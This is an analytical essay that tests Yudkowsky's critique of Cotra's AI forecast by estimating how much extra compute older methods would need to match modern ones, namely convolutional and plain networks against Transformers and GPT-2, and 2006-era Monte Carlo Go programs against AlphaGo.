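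Vaswani and colleagues assume that a card of this type sustains 6 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the two-week run took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3% of GPT-2's compute. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 17.5 for GPT-2 on WikiText-103, less than half the convolutional network's, although GPT-2 was not trained on that dataset. On Billion Word, GPT-2's perplexity was 42, and this was the only one of eight tests on which it didn't set a record. Billion Word's sentences are shuffled, which removes the earlier text that a long window could use. We can't derive a multiplier from these scores because the networks were trained on different data, but GPT-2's advantage appears where distant context is available.

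Dauphin and colleagues also varied the size of the window. Windows longer than 40 words improved perplexity very little, even on WikiText-103, where articles average 4,000 words. They concluded that language modelling doesn't strictly need the unlimited context of a recurrent network. But they tested only their own networks, and other models may be able to gain more from distant words. Kaplan and colleagues later found that a Transformer's loss kept falling up to the 1,024th token.

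A month before the Transformer appeared, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, May 2017) presented a convolutional translation system that beat Google's recurrent GNMT. It scored 25.2 BLEU from English to German, against GNMT's 24.6, after training for 18.5 days on one graphics card. The Transformer soon beat both. The table uses Vaswani and colleagues' compute estimates.

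| Language pair | Convolutional system | Transformer | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.2 BLEU, 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 27.3 BLEU, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.9 |
| English to French | 40.5 BLEU, 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 41.8 BLEU, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6.5 |

The ratios are lower bounds on the multiplier because the convolutional system used more compute and still scored lower. Even the convolutional ensemble that Sanderson and colleagues used for their estimate scored almost a point lower in German.

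Every layer that produced the translation in Gehring and colleagues' system used attention to draw on the source sentence, although they called the system entirely convolutional. In a smaller version with five such layers, keeping attention in only one of them raised perplexity from 6.65 to between 7.09 and 7.66. Using it in all five slowed training by just 4%. A model that continues a text has no source sentence, so a purely convolutional rival to GPT-2 would not have this help.

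### Later tests at larger scale

In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks and Transformers in the way that had made Transformers successful. The networks had about 230 million parameters. They first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, over 524,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, and were then trained on specific tasks. The best convolutional network beat the Transformer on six of seven classification datasets, usually by less than one percentage point. The tasks included detecting abusive comments, judging the tone of reviews and sorting news by topic.

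But the convolutional network did much worse than the Transformer on tasks that involve comparing two texts. On MultiNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the convolutional network got about 75% right and the Transformer 84%. On SQuAD, where the model must answer questions about a passage, the convolutional network scored about 70 and the Transformer about 90. Adding one layer of attention to the convolutional network raised its MultiNLI result to 83%. Tay and colleagues had expected it to fail on these tasks, because the network's filters gave the two texts no way to interact.

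A year later, many of the same researchers compared how roughly ten architectures improve with size in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 100 models, all for the same number of steps. Their results are detailed enough to calculate how much compute a network built on lightweight convolutions needs to match a Transformer. Compute here is in relative units, and the first two convolutional figures are interpolated.

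| Transformer size | Its compute | Its loss | Compute for the convolutional network to match it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.21 | 2.47 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Small | 3.70 | 2.02 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 77 | 6.8 |
| Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | not reached | unknown |

This is a new-milestone test, and the multiplier grows quickly. With the 2021 study's batches, training the Base Transformer would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1% of GPT-2's budget. At that scale, the multiplier is already well above Yudkowsky's figure of 2. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of growth for LSTMs.

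The figure of 6.8 may be too high, because it depends on the largest convolutional network, which did surprisingly badly. The second-largest reached a loss of 1.76 with 41 units of compute. If the earlier trend had continued, 44 units would have been enough to match the Base Transformer, for a multiplier of 3.9. The way Tay and colleagues enlarged the models may explain the poor result. The largest Transformer had more and wider attention heads than the next size down, but the largest convolutional network gained only wider feed-forward layers, with no added capacity in its filters.

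On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tasks, the second-largest convolutional network scored 65.6 and the Small Transformer 65.3, but the convolutional network used 11 times as much compute. Lightweight convolutions date from 2019, so Yudkowsky's rule excludes them, and their filters are simpler than those used in 2016. Both studies also trained models to fill gaps in a text, which isn't quite GPT-2's task.

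Convolution can still help a language model that has attention. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) added filters four tokens wide, whose weights change with the current token, to Transformers of 150 million to 2 billion parameters. A Transformer without the filters would need 1.33 times as much compute to match one with them on the inputs of attention, and 1.60 times as much to match one with them after every linear layer. The filters handle short phrases with little compute and leave distant words to attention.

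### Convolutional networks against vision Transformers

A vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Each patch can attend to every other from the first layer. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), when Google researchers introduced the design in 2020, it beat ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, with less training compute. ResNets still did better when both were trained on less data. Many researchers concluded that convolution helped networks learn from small data sets but would lose its value at scale.

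The comparison was not entirely fair, since the ResNet design was five years old. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later work found that ResNets reach similar accuracy to ViTs when trained with modern procedures. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading vision Transformers. Researchers had studied many of its design choices separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them.

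Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave convolutional networks about as much compute as some large ViTs had received. They used the 2021 NFNet family without changing its design. They first trained the networks on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about 4 billion labelled images, for between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core hours. The loss fell along a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. They then trained the networks briefly on ImageNet. To compare compute, they ran the original code of three published ViTs on the same type of chip and estimated how long full training would take.

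| Network | Pre-training (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The first two ViTs imply a multiplier of about 0.9 for the convolutional network. This depends somewhat on the hardware, because the NFNets suit TPU-v4 chips especially well. On the older TPU-v3, the NFNet would take about 250,000 core hours (the paper has "250", evidently in thousands) and ViT-g/14 took 210,000, which gives a multiplier of 1.2.

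Small differences in accuracy this close to the top of the scale also correspond to large differences in compute. ViT-G/14 took 2.3 times as long as ViT-g/14 and scored a quarter of a point higher, so a difference of 0.1 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute. With repeated augmentation, which shows the network several altered copies of each image in a batch, the NFNet reached 90.4%. The multiplier is near 1, but these results determine it only to within a factor of two at best.

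Unlike the LSTM estimates, this estimate needs no extrapolation. A TPU-v4 core can perform at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Even if the cores ran at a third of that speed, the largest NFNet run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about nine times GPT-2's compute.

The NFNets would fail a strict version of Yudkowsky's rule, however. Most earlier convolutional networks relied on batch normalization. The NFNets train stably without it, partly because of adaptive gradient clipping, a 2021 method that limits each training step according to the size of the weights it changes. The final training on ImageNet used sharpness-aware minimization, a 2020 method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Repeated augmentation, another ingredient, dates from 2019. Some ingredients are older, such as stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. The experiment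 compares convolution with attention using modern training methods for both, so it doesn't show what 2017 image-recognition technology could have done with the same compute.

*nnFoundation* (September 2026) suggests that the tie doesn't extend to all kinds of images. It trained both kinds of network on three-dimensional medical scans. The Transformers improved strongly with larger models and more compute, but the convolutional networks didn't improve consistently. The developers therefore released a large Transformer and a small convolutional network, which had complementary strengths on global and local tasks.

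This doesn't overturn the finding of Smith and colleagues, because the training was so different. The networks in *nnFoundation* learned from unlabelled scans by reconstructing hidden parts of them. Researchers popularized that method with vision Transformers, which can skip the hidden patches, while an ordinary convolutional network has to process the gaps. A larger convolutional network did better on two detection datasets, but the results varied a lot and the developers judged that it needed too much extra compute.

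### Plain networks on faster hardware

In image recognition, an even older method, the plain multilayer network, also caught up when run on new hardware. In such a network, every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next, and the design doesn't indicate which pixels are neighbours. Researchers had trained these networks since the 1980s with backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributes to the error, but by 2006 they had had little success with deep ones.

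Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep plain networks just needed more training. They used a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. Training it took 114.5 hours and would have taken about half a year without the card. The network misread 0.35% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The previous records were 0.40% for a convolutional network from 2003 and 0.39% for a more complicated system from 2006. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several plain networks.

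This is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that deeper networks did not work before 2006. The training method was decades old. The other important technique, published in 2003, distorted the training images so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Given enough compute, a simpler method using 2006 technology could therefore have beaten that year's best result. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress may matter more than algorithmic progress. But their record beat the previous one by only four or five digits out of 10,000, which could easily be luck, and MNIST is an easy test, with small, centred digits on a blank background.

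In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tried plain networks on harder pictures. They added newer parts, such as connections that skip layers, but no filters or patches. Their largest network trained for 800 passes over 12 million images from an extended version of ImageNet. This took about 100 hours on one graphics card, close to the time taken in 2010, but used roughly 600 times as much compute.

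| Network | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no pre-training | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Plain network, pre-trained | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| ResNet18, no pre-training | 93.2% | 69.7% |

Pre-training brought the plain network level with ResNet18, a small convolutional network from 2015, on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from resolution, since the plain network took images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The gain from averaging crops suggests that the position of objects also matters. Objects are mostly centred in CIFAR-10 but can be anywhere in ImageNet. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, while a plain network has to learn separately what a dog looks like in each position.

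The plain networks improved steadily with compute, along power laws with exponents of 0.12 to 0.35 depending on the test. At those rates, halving the error takes between 7 and 320 times as much compute. The pre-trained network would need to nearly halve its ImageNet error to match ResNet18 without extra crops. Bachmann and colleagues also found that, for plain networks, more of any extra compute should go to new images than to larger models, with the number of images growing as compute to the power of 0.65. A plain network of 67 million parameters needs about 1/200 as many operations per image as a ResNet of similar size, so it is likely to run out of labelled images before compute.

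### Why images and text give different multipliers

Convolution suits image classification because nearby pixels form edges, edges form parts, and a part means much the same wherever it appears. The network also shrinks the image in stages, so a few dozen layers can combine evidence from the whole image into one label. Attention can learn the same regularities from enough examples, but it may then have little advantage over convolution. That would explain a compute multiplier near 1 at large scale.

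Predicting text often depends on a particular earlier word, and which word matters changes from sentence to sentence. Small language models may lose little by missing these links, because they are still learning spelling, grammar and common phrases from nearby words. Larger models have already learned those, so more of their remaining error comes from failing to use distant text. A convolutional network's disadvantage should therefore grow with scale, as Tay and colleagues found.

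How well a convolutional network performs probably depends more on the task than on whether the input is text or images. Convolutional networks did well at detecting abusive comments, where a few words can be enough to decide, and badly at comparing two sentences. Some visual tasks may likewise depend on relations between distant parts of an image, which could help explain the medical results. A good classification score is therefore weak evidence that a convolutional network could match GPT-2.

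Differences in research effort also explain some of the contrast. Researchers kept improving convolutional networks for images after the ViT appeared, and the NFNets benefited from that work. In language, most researchers moved to Transformers within a few years, and nobody worked as much on the gated networks of 2016 or trained them with a budget like GPT-2's. Better training might lower their multiplier considerably, as it did for ResNets, but a filter still couldn't find a distant word by its content.

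## Go programs before deep learning

In his second case, Yudkowsky supposes that the Go technology of 2006 could play like a professional if it had between 8 and 16 times AlphaGo's compute. A team in 2006 could have used that compute to run the best search program of the day for longer, or to train a large neural network on records of human games.

Search was the obvious choice in 2006, because Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was first used for Go that year. Rémi Coulom introduced it in his program Crazy Stone, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known rule for guiding it, and a program called MoGo used small patterns to make its simulated games more realistic. But neural networks were also available. Backpropagation was about twenty years old, and Silver and colleagues cite earlier convolutional networks that judged positions on small boards, though only at the level of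 weak amateurs.

### Why faster computers had helped so little

Before MCTS, Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge and the kind of search that works in chess. A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move. More compute lets it look further ahead.

Looking further ahead takes much more compute in Go than in chess, because a typical position has about 250 legal moves in Go and 35 in chess. Even with perfect pruning, which skips every line of play that can't affect the choice, each extra move of depth multiplies the compute by about √250 ≈ 16 in Go and √35 ≈ 6 in chess.

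The scoring formula was a worse problem. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but counting territory is less reliable in Go because a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to make up for it. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reports that the best formulas for Go scored positions at beginner level. With a bad formula, a deeper search mostly gets better at finding positions that the formula scores too highly.

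The historical record fits this explanation. Pascutto writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that progress had been "at a snail's pace" until 2006, with the best programs about as strong as an average amateur. Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues judged in *FUEGO*, a paper about their own Go program, that the field had advanced more in four years of MCTS than in the two decades before. Ordinary processors became at least a thousand times faster in those two decades, so the older programs can't have gained much from each doubling of speed.

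### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

MCTS replaces the scoring formula with statistics from simulated games. In each round, the program follows a path through its tree of known positions to the edge (selection), adds a new position (expansion), plays the game out from there (simulation) and records the winner at each position along the path (update).

The selection step uses a score to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, known as UCT, gives each move the score

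W/N + C × √(ln P / N).

N is the number of simulated games that used the move, W is how many of them the player won, P is the number of simulated games that passed through the parent position, and C sets how much the program explores. Suppose C is 1 and the program has simulated 100 games from a position. Move A has won 48 of 80 and move B has won 9 of 20. A's score is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, so the program tries B next, even though B has won less often. If B keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to A.

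With enough simulations, UCT is certain to find the best move, so the 2006 method has no ceiling in principle. This seems to favour Yudkowsky's opponents, but the guarantee gives no useful estimate of how long the search takes. If a move looks good for a million simulations before the program finds the reply that refutes it, the program may need millions more to bring the move's average down.

### The record up to 2015

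Amateur ranks in Go run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

The strongest programs before Monte Carlo tree search held a rank of 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. By about 2011, the program Zen had reached 4 dan there, which put it in the top 5% of ranked players. By 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan. On the small 9×9 board, Fuego beat the top professional Zhou Junxun in an even game in 2009. On the full 19×19 board, programs still needed a handicap to beat professionals.

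| Year | Winning program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 and 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 and 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

The handicap fell by about one stone a year because of both better software and faster machines. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen beat MoGo with a single four-core machine against MoGo's 640 cores. MoGo's hardware advantage of more than seven doublings did not make up for its weaker software. Even in 2013, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud) described programs as "still by far weaker than the best human players".

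### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used new methods to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained the main policy network, which had 13 layers, to predict the human's next move in about 28 million positions from KGS games between strong amateurs. The best version was right 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to make it win more often.

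The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on the human games, it memorised who had won each one, and its squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by having the policy networks play 30 million new games and training the value network on only one position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both training and new games.

During a game, the policy network's move probabilities replace part of the exploration bonus in the selection step. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. A much simpler model chooses the moves in that simulation. It predicts only 24% of human moves but takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

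Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo against the leading programs, with about five seconds per move. They fixed the Elo scale by giving Fan Hui his existing rating of 2,908.

| Player | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui, 2 dan professional | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
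| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Pachi, 400,000 simulations per move | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Fuego, 100,000 simulations per move | 16 | 0 | 1,148 |
| GNU Go, using methods from before MCTS | 1 | 0 | 431 |

DeepMind also tested single-machine AlphaGo with parts removed. Without either network it scored 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised the score to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. Together, the networks therefore added about 1,400 points with the same 48 processors, although they also needed the graphics chips.

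Hardware made a large difference to AlphaGo too. With one graphics chip and two seconds per move, it scored only 2,181. In March 2016, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that this was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. He suggested running those programs on a cluster like AlphaGo's to separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of the ideas. Without such a test, the best available evidence is how much MCTS programs gained from smaller increases in hardware.

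### What each doubling of simulations was worth

Crazy Stone was rated 979 points below Fan Hui. If it started with the same compute as AlphaGo, multiplying that compute by 8 to 16 would be three or four doublings, and each doubling would have to add about 250 to 330 points to close the gap.

A weak MCTS program can gain that much. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports games between MoGo and a copy of itself that ran twice as many simulations per move. The table adds the Elo difference that each result implies.

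| Simulations per move | Games won with twice as many (19×19) | Implied Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain from added compute shrinks quickly, and games between copies of one program exaggerate it. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) reports that going from one core to two added 380 points when the program Pachi played itself, but only 150 against another program, Fuego. If the same ratio applies to MoGo, its first three gains would each be about 100 to 155 points against a different program, and its last about 24.

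Baudiš and Gailly also measured Pachi against Fuego over a wide range, from about 16,000 to 8 million simulations per move. Each doubling added about 100 points in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the top. They saw no sign of a plateau. The middle of the range, around 250,000 simulations on 16 threads, is probably close to what Crazy Stone ran in DeepMind's tournament, so these gains are a reasonable guide to how much it would have gained from more hardware.

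### The estimate for Go

If each doubling of hardware added 100 rating points, Crazy Stone would need 979/100 = 9.8 doublings to reach Fan Hui's level, or about 890 times its tournament hardware. If each doubling added only 50 points, it would need 19.6 doublings, or about 780,000 times its tournament hardware.

Yudkowsky's multiplier is relative to AlphaGo's compute, though, which was much greater than Crazy Stone's. A graphics chip of 2015 could perform on the order of 100 times as many arithmetic operations per second as one processor core. If each graphics chip counts as 100 cores, AlphaGo had about 27 times Crazy Stone's compute on one machine and about 590 times in its distributed form.

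The gains shrank over the range that Baudiš and Gailly tested, so the table also includes two ways the decline could continue. In both, the first doubling adds 100 points and the sixth adds 50, which matches their measurements between 250,000 and 8 million simulations.

| Elo gain per doubling | Doublings to reach Fan Hui | Multiple of one-machine AlphaGo's compute | Multiple of distributed AlphaGo's compute |
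|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100 | 9.8 | 33 | 1.5 |
| Constant 50 | 19.6 | 30,000 | 1,300 |
| 500/5, 500/6, 500/7 and so on | 28 | 10 million | 460,000 |
| Each gain 13% smaller than the last | Never (at most 770 points) | No finite multiple | No finite multiple |

The first row is surprisingly favorable to the forecast. If every doubling of compute added 100 points, Crazy Stone could reach Fan Hui's level with 1.5 times the distributed AlphaGo's compute and match the distributed AlphaGo with only about 7.5 times. But Pachi's gains had already fallen to half that rate after five doublings, and Crazy Stone would need nearly ten to reach Fan Hui's level. These figures also depend on tree search making full use of the arithmetic power of graphics chips, which suit large networks much better than simulated games full of branching decisions.

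The last two rows fit the same two measurements, but Crazy Stone eventually matches AlphaGo in only one of them. Go programmers argued about a similar limit in 2011. Richard Segal, who had adapted Fuego to run on IBM supercomputers, fitted a curve to Fuego's results against itself and concluded that it would level off well below expert play. On a mailing list for Go programmers, Don Dailey (2011) objected that Segal's paper put the ceiling 4,154 points above Fuego's level with one minute per game, which would be far above the best human. Segal acknowledged that curve-fitting might not distinguish a ceiling from very slow improvement.

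Dailey's objection looks weaker after correcting for the way self-play exaggerates gains. At the ratio that Baudiš and Gailly found, 4,154 points become about 1,600. Fuego scored 1,148 in DeepMind's tournament with 100,000 simulations per move, far more than it could run on one processor with a minute for the whole game. Adding 1,600 points to that score would put the ceiling below 2,800, a little short of Fan Hui. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a single doubling in a different program.

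The 979-point gap is also uncertain. Fan Hui's rating in the table is based on only ten games against AlphaGo, five formal and five informal, of which he won two. One more or one fewer win would move him by about 100 points relative to the programs. The gap to Lee Sedol, whose level Brundage puts at around 3,500, is 600 points larger.

### Starting from 2006 instead of 2015

DeepMind tested Crazy Stone after nine years of improvements, which Yudkowsky's test excludes. GNU Go's rating of 431 is a better guide to how well programs played in 2006, because its rank of 5 kyu is close to that of the best programs before MCTS. If an early MCTS program played at that level on one processor, it would be 2,477 points below Fan Hui. Even if every doubling of compute added 100 points, the program would need about 25 doublings, which would bring it to 1,500 times the compute of the distributed AlphaGo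 and 34,000 times that of the single-machine version.

Some of the later improvements also became more valuable as compute grew. Baudiš and Gailly switched off parts of Pachi one at a time and measured how much weaker it played with a small, medium and large number of simulations.

| Part switched off | About 5,000 simulations | 20,000 simulations | 250,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for capturing and escaping in simulated games | −563 | −700 | −949 |
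| Small board patterns in simulated games | −324 | −447 | −502 |
| Preference for moves near the last one | −66 | −66 | −121 |

The results in the first column are against a different opponent, so the increase from the first column to the second is less reliable. Still, a program with cruder simulated games would fall further behind one with better simulated games as both received more compute. MoGo had the first versions of these patterns by the end of 2006, but the earliest Crazy Stone had much less of this kind of Go knowledge.

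A program from 2006 would also have had trouble using AlphaGo's hardware. The simplest way for several processors to share one search tree is to lock it while one of them changes it. Enzenberger and colleagues found that with this method, Fuego gained nothing from more than three processors on the full board. Their version without locks kept improving up to at least seven processors, and they also used a technique from 2008 that discourages processors from exploring the same moves. A strict test would have to exclude both techniques, or let a few processors run for a very long time.

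### Positions that more simulations did not fix

MCTS programs repeated some mistakes however long they searched, which average ratings don't show. In their 2013 study *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested leading programs on positions they had designed to expose these mistakes, giving each program from 1,000 to 128,000 simulations per move.

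One set contained 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither player can attack without losing their own stones. Random moves tend to break the standoff, so the simulated games are misleading about who is winning. Zen solved all 33 at its best, but Fuego, whose simulations did not handle seki specially, failed on about half. Running 128 times as many simulations helped most programs only slightly, although Aya improved from 27 positions solved to 32.

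In the other set, White had two groups of stones that a competent player could easily keep alive, so Black was losing. If random play keeps each group alive 60% of the time, both survive in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of simulated games, and the program rates Black as ahead. A deep enough search could settle one fight, but a second independent fight multiplies the number of move sequences to search. Even with 128,000 simulations, Fuego never put Black's chances of winning at 30% or less in any of the 15 positions.

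Bourki and colleagues found a position where MoGo played worse when it searched more. Black had already won a capturing race, so any further move in it was wasted. MoGo correctly played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Bourki and colleagues describe such positions as easy even for beginners.

These tests don't show that MCTS would still fail with a billion simulations. Huang and Müller's positions were all on the 9×9 board, and their largest search was small by AlphaGo's standards. But a full-sized board has room for many more fights at once, and a professional would steer the game towards positions the program misjudges. Gains from more simulations will therefore probably shrink faster against strong humans than against other programs, which share many of the same weaknesses.

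### Playing compute and training compute

The estimate so far includes only the compute a program uses while playing, but AlphaGo also used a lot of compute in training. DeepMind trained the first policy network for three weeks on 50 graphics chips, improved it through self-play for a day, and trained the value network for a week.

By a rough count from the design details in Silver and colleagues' paper, training AlphaGo took around 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-2's training compute. One pass through the policy network takes about 2.8 billion operations, and a training step takes about three times that for each position. Training the first policy network on 340 million batches of 16 positions therefore took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the value network and self-play games account for the rest. The distributed AlphaGo's chips could perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a two-hour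 game took less than 10¹⁹ FLOP.

If training compute also counts, the 2006 program could use as much compute on a single game as AlphaGo used in its whole training run. That would multiply the program's compute by at least another 16, or four doublings. At 50 to 100 points per doubling, this would add 200 to 400 points to its starting 431, still leaving it far short of AlphaGo.

Training explains why AlphaGo needed so little compute per move. The self-play version of its policy network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 simulations per move. At the speed Baudiš and Gailly report, those simulations would take Pachi about 26 seconds on one processor thread, or a few hundred billion operations. The network used about a hundredth as many. Matching AlphaGo at a professional's level would probably take an MCTS program thousands of times AlphaGo's compute or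 more. The same asymmetry appears between old and new chess engines.

### Could a team in 2006 have trained a network instead?

In 2006, a team with AlphaGo's training compute would have had suitable data. That year David Stern, Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel trained a pattern-matching system on 181,000 expert games, slightly more than the 160,000 that DeepMind later took from KGS. The system predicted 34% of the experts' moves.

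Convolutional networks followed almost at once. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever, who later worked on AlphaGo, and Vinod Nair used a group of them to correctly predict about 37% of expert moves. Their best single network had fewer than 10,000 weights, while AlphaGo's policy network had about 3.9 million. The best result from outside DeepMind before AlphaGo was 44%. These figures come from different collections of games, but they suggest that the early networks were far too small.

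In 2014 Chris Maddison and colleagues, several of whom went on to build AlphaGo, presented a larger network that played without search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched an MCTS program that simulated a million positions per move. It won only 11% of games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations. The two results are consistent, because a million positions is only a few thousand complete games, far fewer than Pachi simulated.

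Depth was also an obstacle. AlphaGo's policy network has 12 hidden layers. Its units are rectifiers, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Many older networks used the logistic curve, whose slope is never more than 1/4. An error signal passing back through 12 such layers can shrink by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million, unless large weights compensate. A moderately deep Go network may still have been possible in 2006, since Cireşan and colleagues later trained a network with five hidden layers using old methods and a fast graphics card. Twelve layers would have been much harder without rectifiers or better ways of setting the initial weights.

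Tests of AlphaGo suggest that a weaker network would still have been useful. When DeepMind gave the policy network only the most basic description of the board, its accuracy fell to 47.6%, and AlphaGo with this network won 15% of games against the usual version. A loss of about 300 Elo points would leave the single-machine version at roughly 2,600, well above any earlier program. AlphaGo gained about 56 points per doubling of hardware between the single-machine and distributed versions, so 8 to 16 times as much hardware might add 170 to 220 points, which would bring the weaker version close to Fan Hui's level.

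That calculation assumes the 2006 team also had AlphaGo's value network, which was worth 474 points. They would have had to think of training it on one position from each of millions of self-play games, and of combining its evaluations with the results of simulated games. They would also have needed a way to guide the search with a network's move probabilities, for which AlphaGo used a variant of a 2011 method. The mathematics was available, but a team that worked all this out would have invented most of AlphaGo, so it's hard to call the result 2006 technology.

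Facebook's program Darkforest suggests that these ideas mattered more than a huge budget. According to Brundage, only one or two people worked on it. After they combined a convolutional network with MCTS, the program reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two to three ranks higher than a few months earlier. Its largest version used 64 graphics chips, about a third as many as AlphaGo used against Fan Hui.

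## Whether the tests refute the forecast they were aimed at

A Go program from 2006 would probably need thousands of times AlphaGo's compute to match it, and a plain LSTM might need hundreds of times GPT-2's. Both figures are far above the ones Yudkowsky derived from Cotra's forecast. Written out in full, his argument against the forecast is:

1. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years.
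2. If so, the older methods should have needed only about twice GPT-2's compute and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's.
3. In fact the older methods would have needed far more compute, or could not have done it with any amount.
4. The assumption is therefore false, and the forecast fails with it.

The last step needs more support than Yudkowsky gives it. A wrong halving time refutes the forecast only if no better estimate could replace it.

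### What Cotra assumed about progress

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra says her halving times describe "relatively incremental and steady progress" in architectures and learning algorithms. She separately considers the chance that a breakthrough makes it feasible to train a transformative model when that had been impossible or astronomically expensive. Both of Yudkowsky's test periods contain a breakthrough (the Transformer in one, deep learning in the other), so she could say she never meant her halving time to cover those periods.

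That defence is weak because the forecast runs to the end of the century, and nobody should expect eighty years of AI research without a breakthrough. Her dates also depend heavily on the halving time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model treats algorithmic efficiency as one fixed value instead of a range that changes over time.

Cotra gave a different answer in the comments below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had asked for responses to the two test cases. He guessed that she would call 2.5 years an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. In her reply, she defined the compute a task requires in a given year by describing a hypothetical team, about the size of AlphaGo's, that sets out in that year to solve the task. The team has roughly two to five years and any budget, even more money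 than exists, and it can buy unlimited computing power, data and low-skilled labour at that year's prices. The smallest budget with which it could succeed measures the task's difficulty, and the compute it would buy out of that budget is the compute requirement.

Yudkowsky's tests allow only the technology available at a given date, while Cotra's definition lets a team keep inventing. A team that began in early 2017 would still have been working when Google's researchers published the Transformer that June, and might have come up with something similar. A team that began in 2006 would have had until 2011 at the latest. With unlimited compute, it might have combined a convolutional network with tree search. Cotra's definition would count that as a success, even though the team would have had to invent most of AlphaGo. She thought good researchers could have reached GPT's level a couple of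 years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's several years early with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

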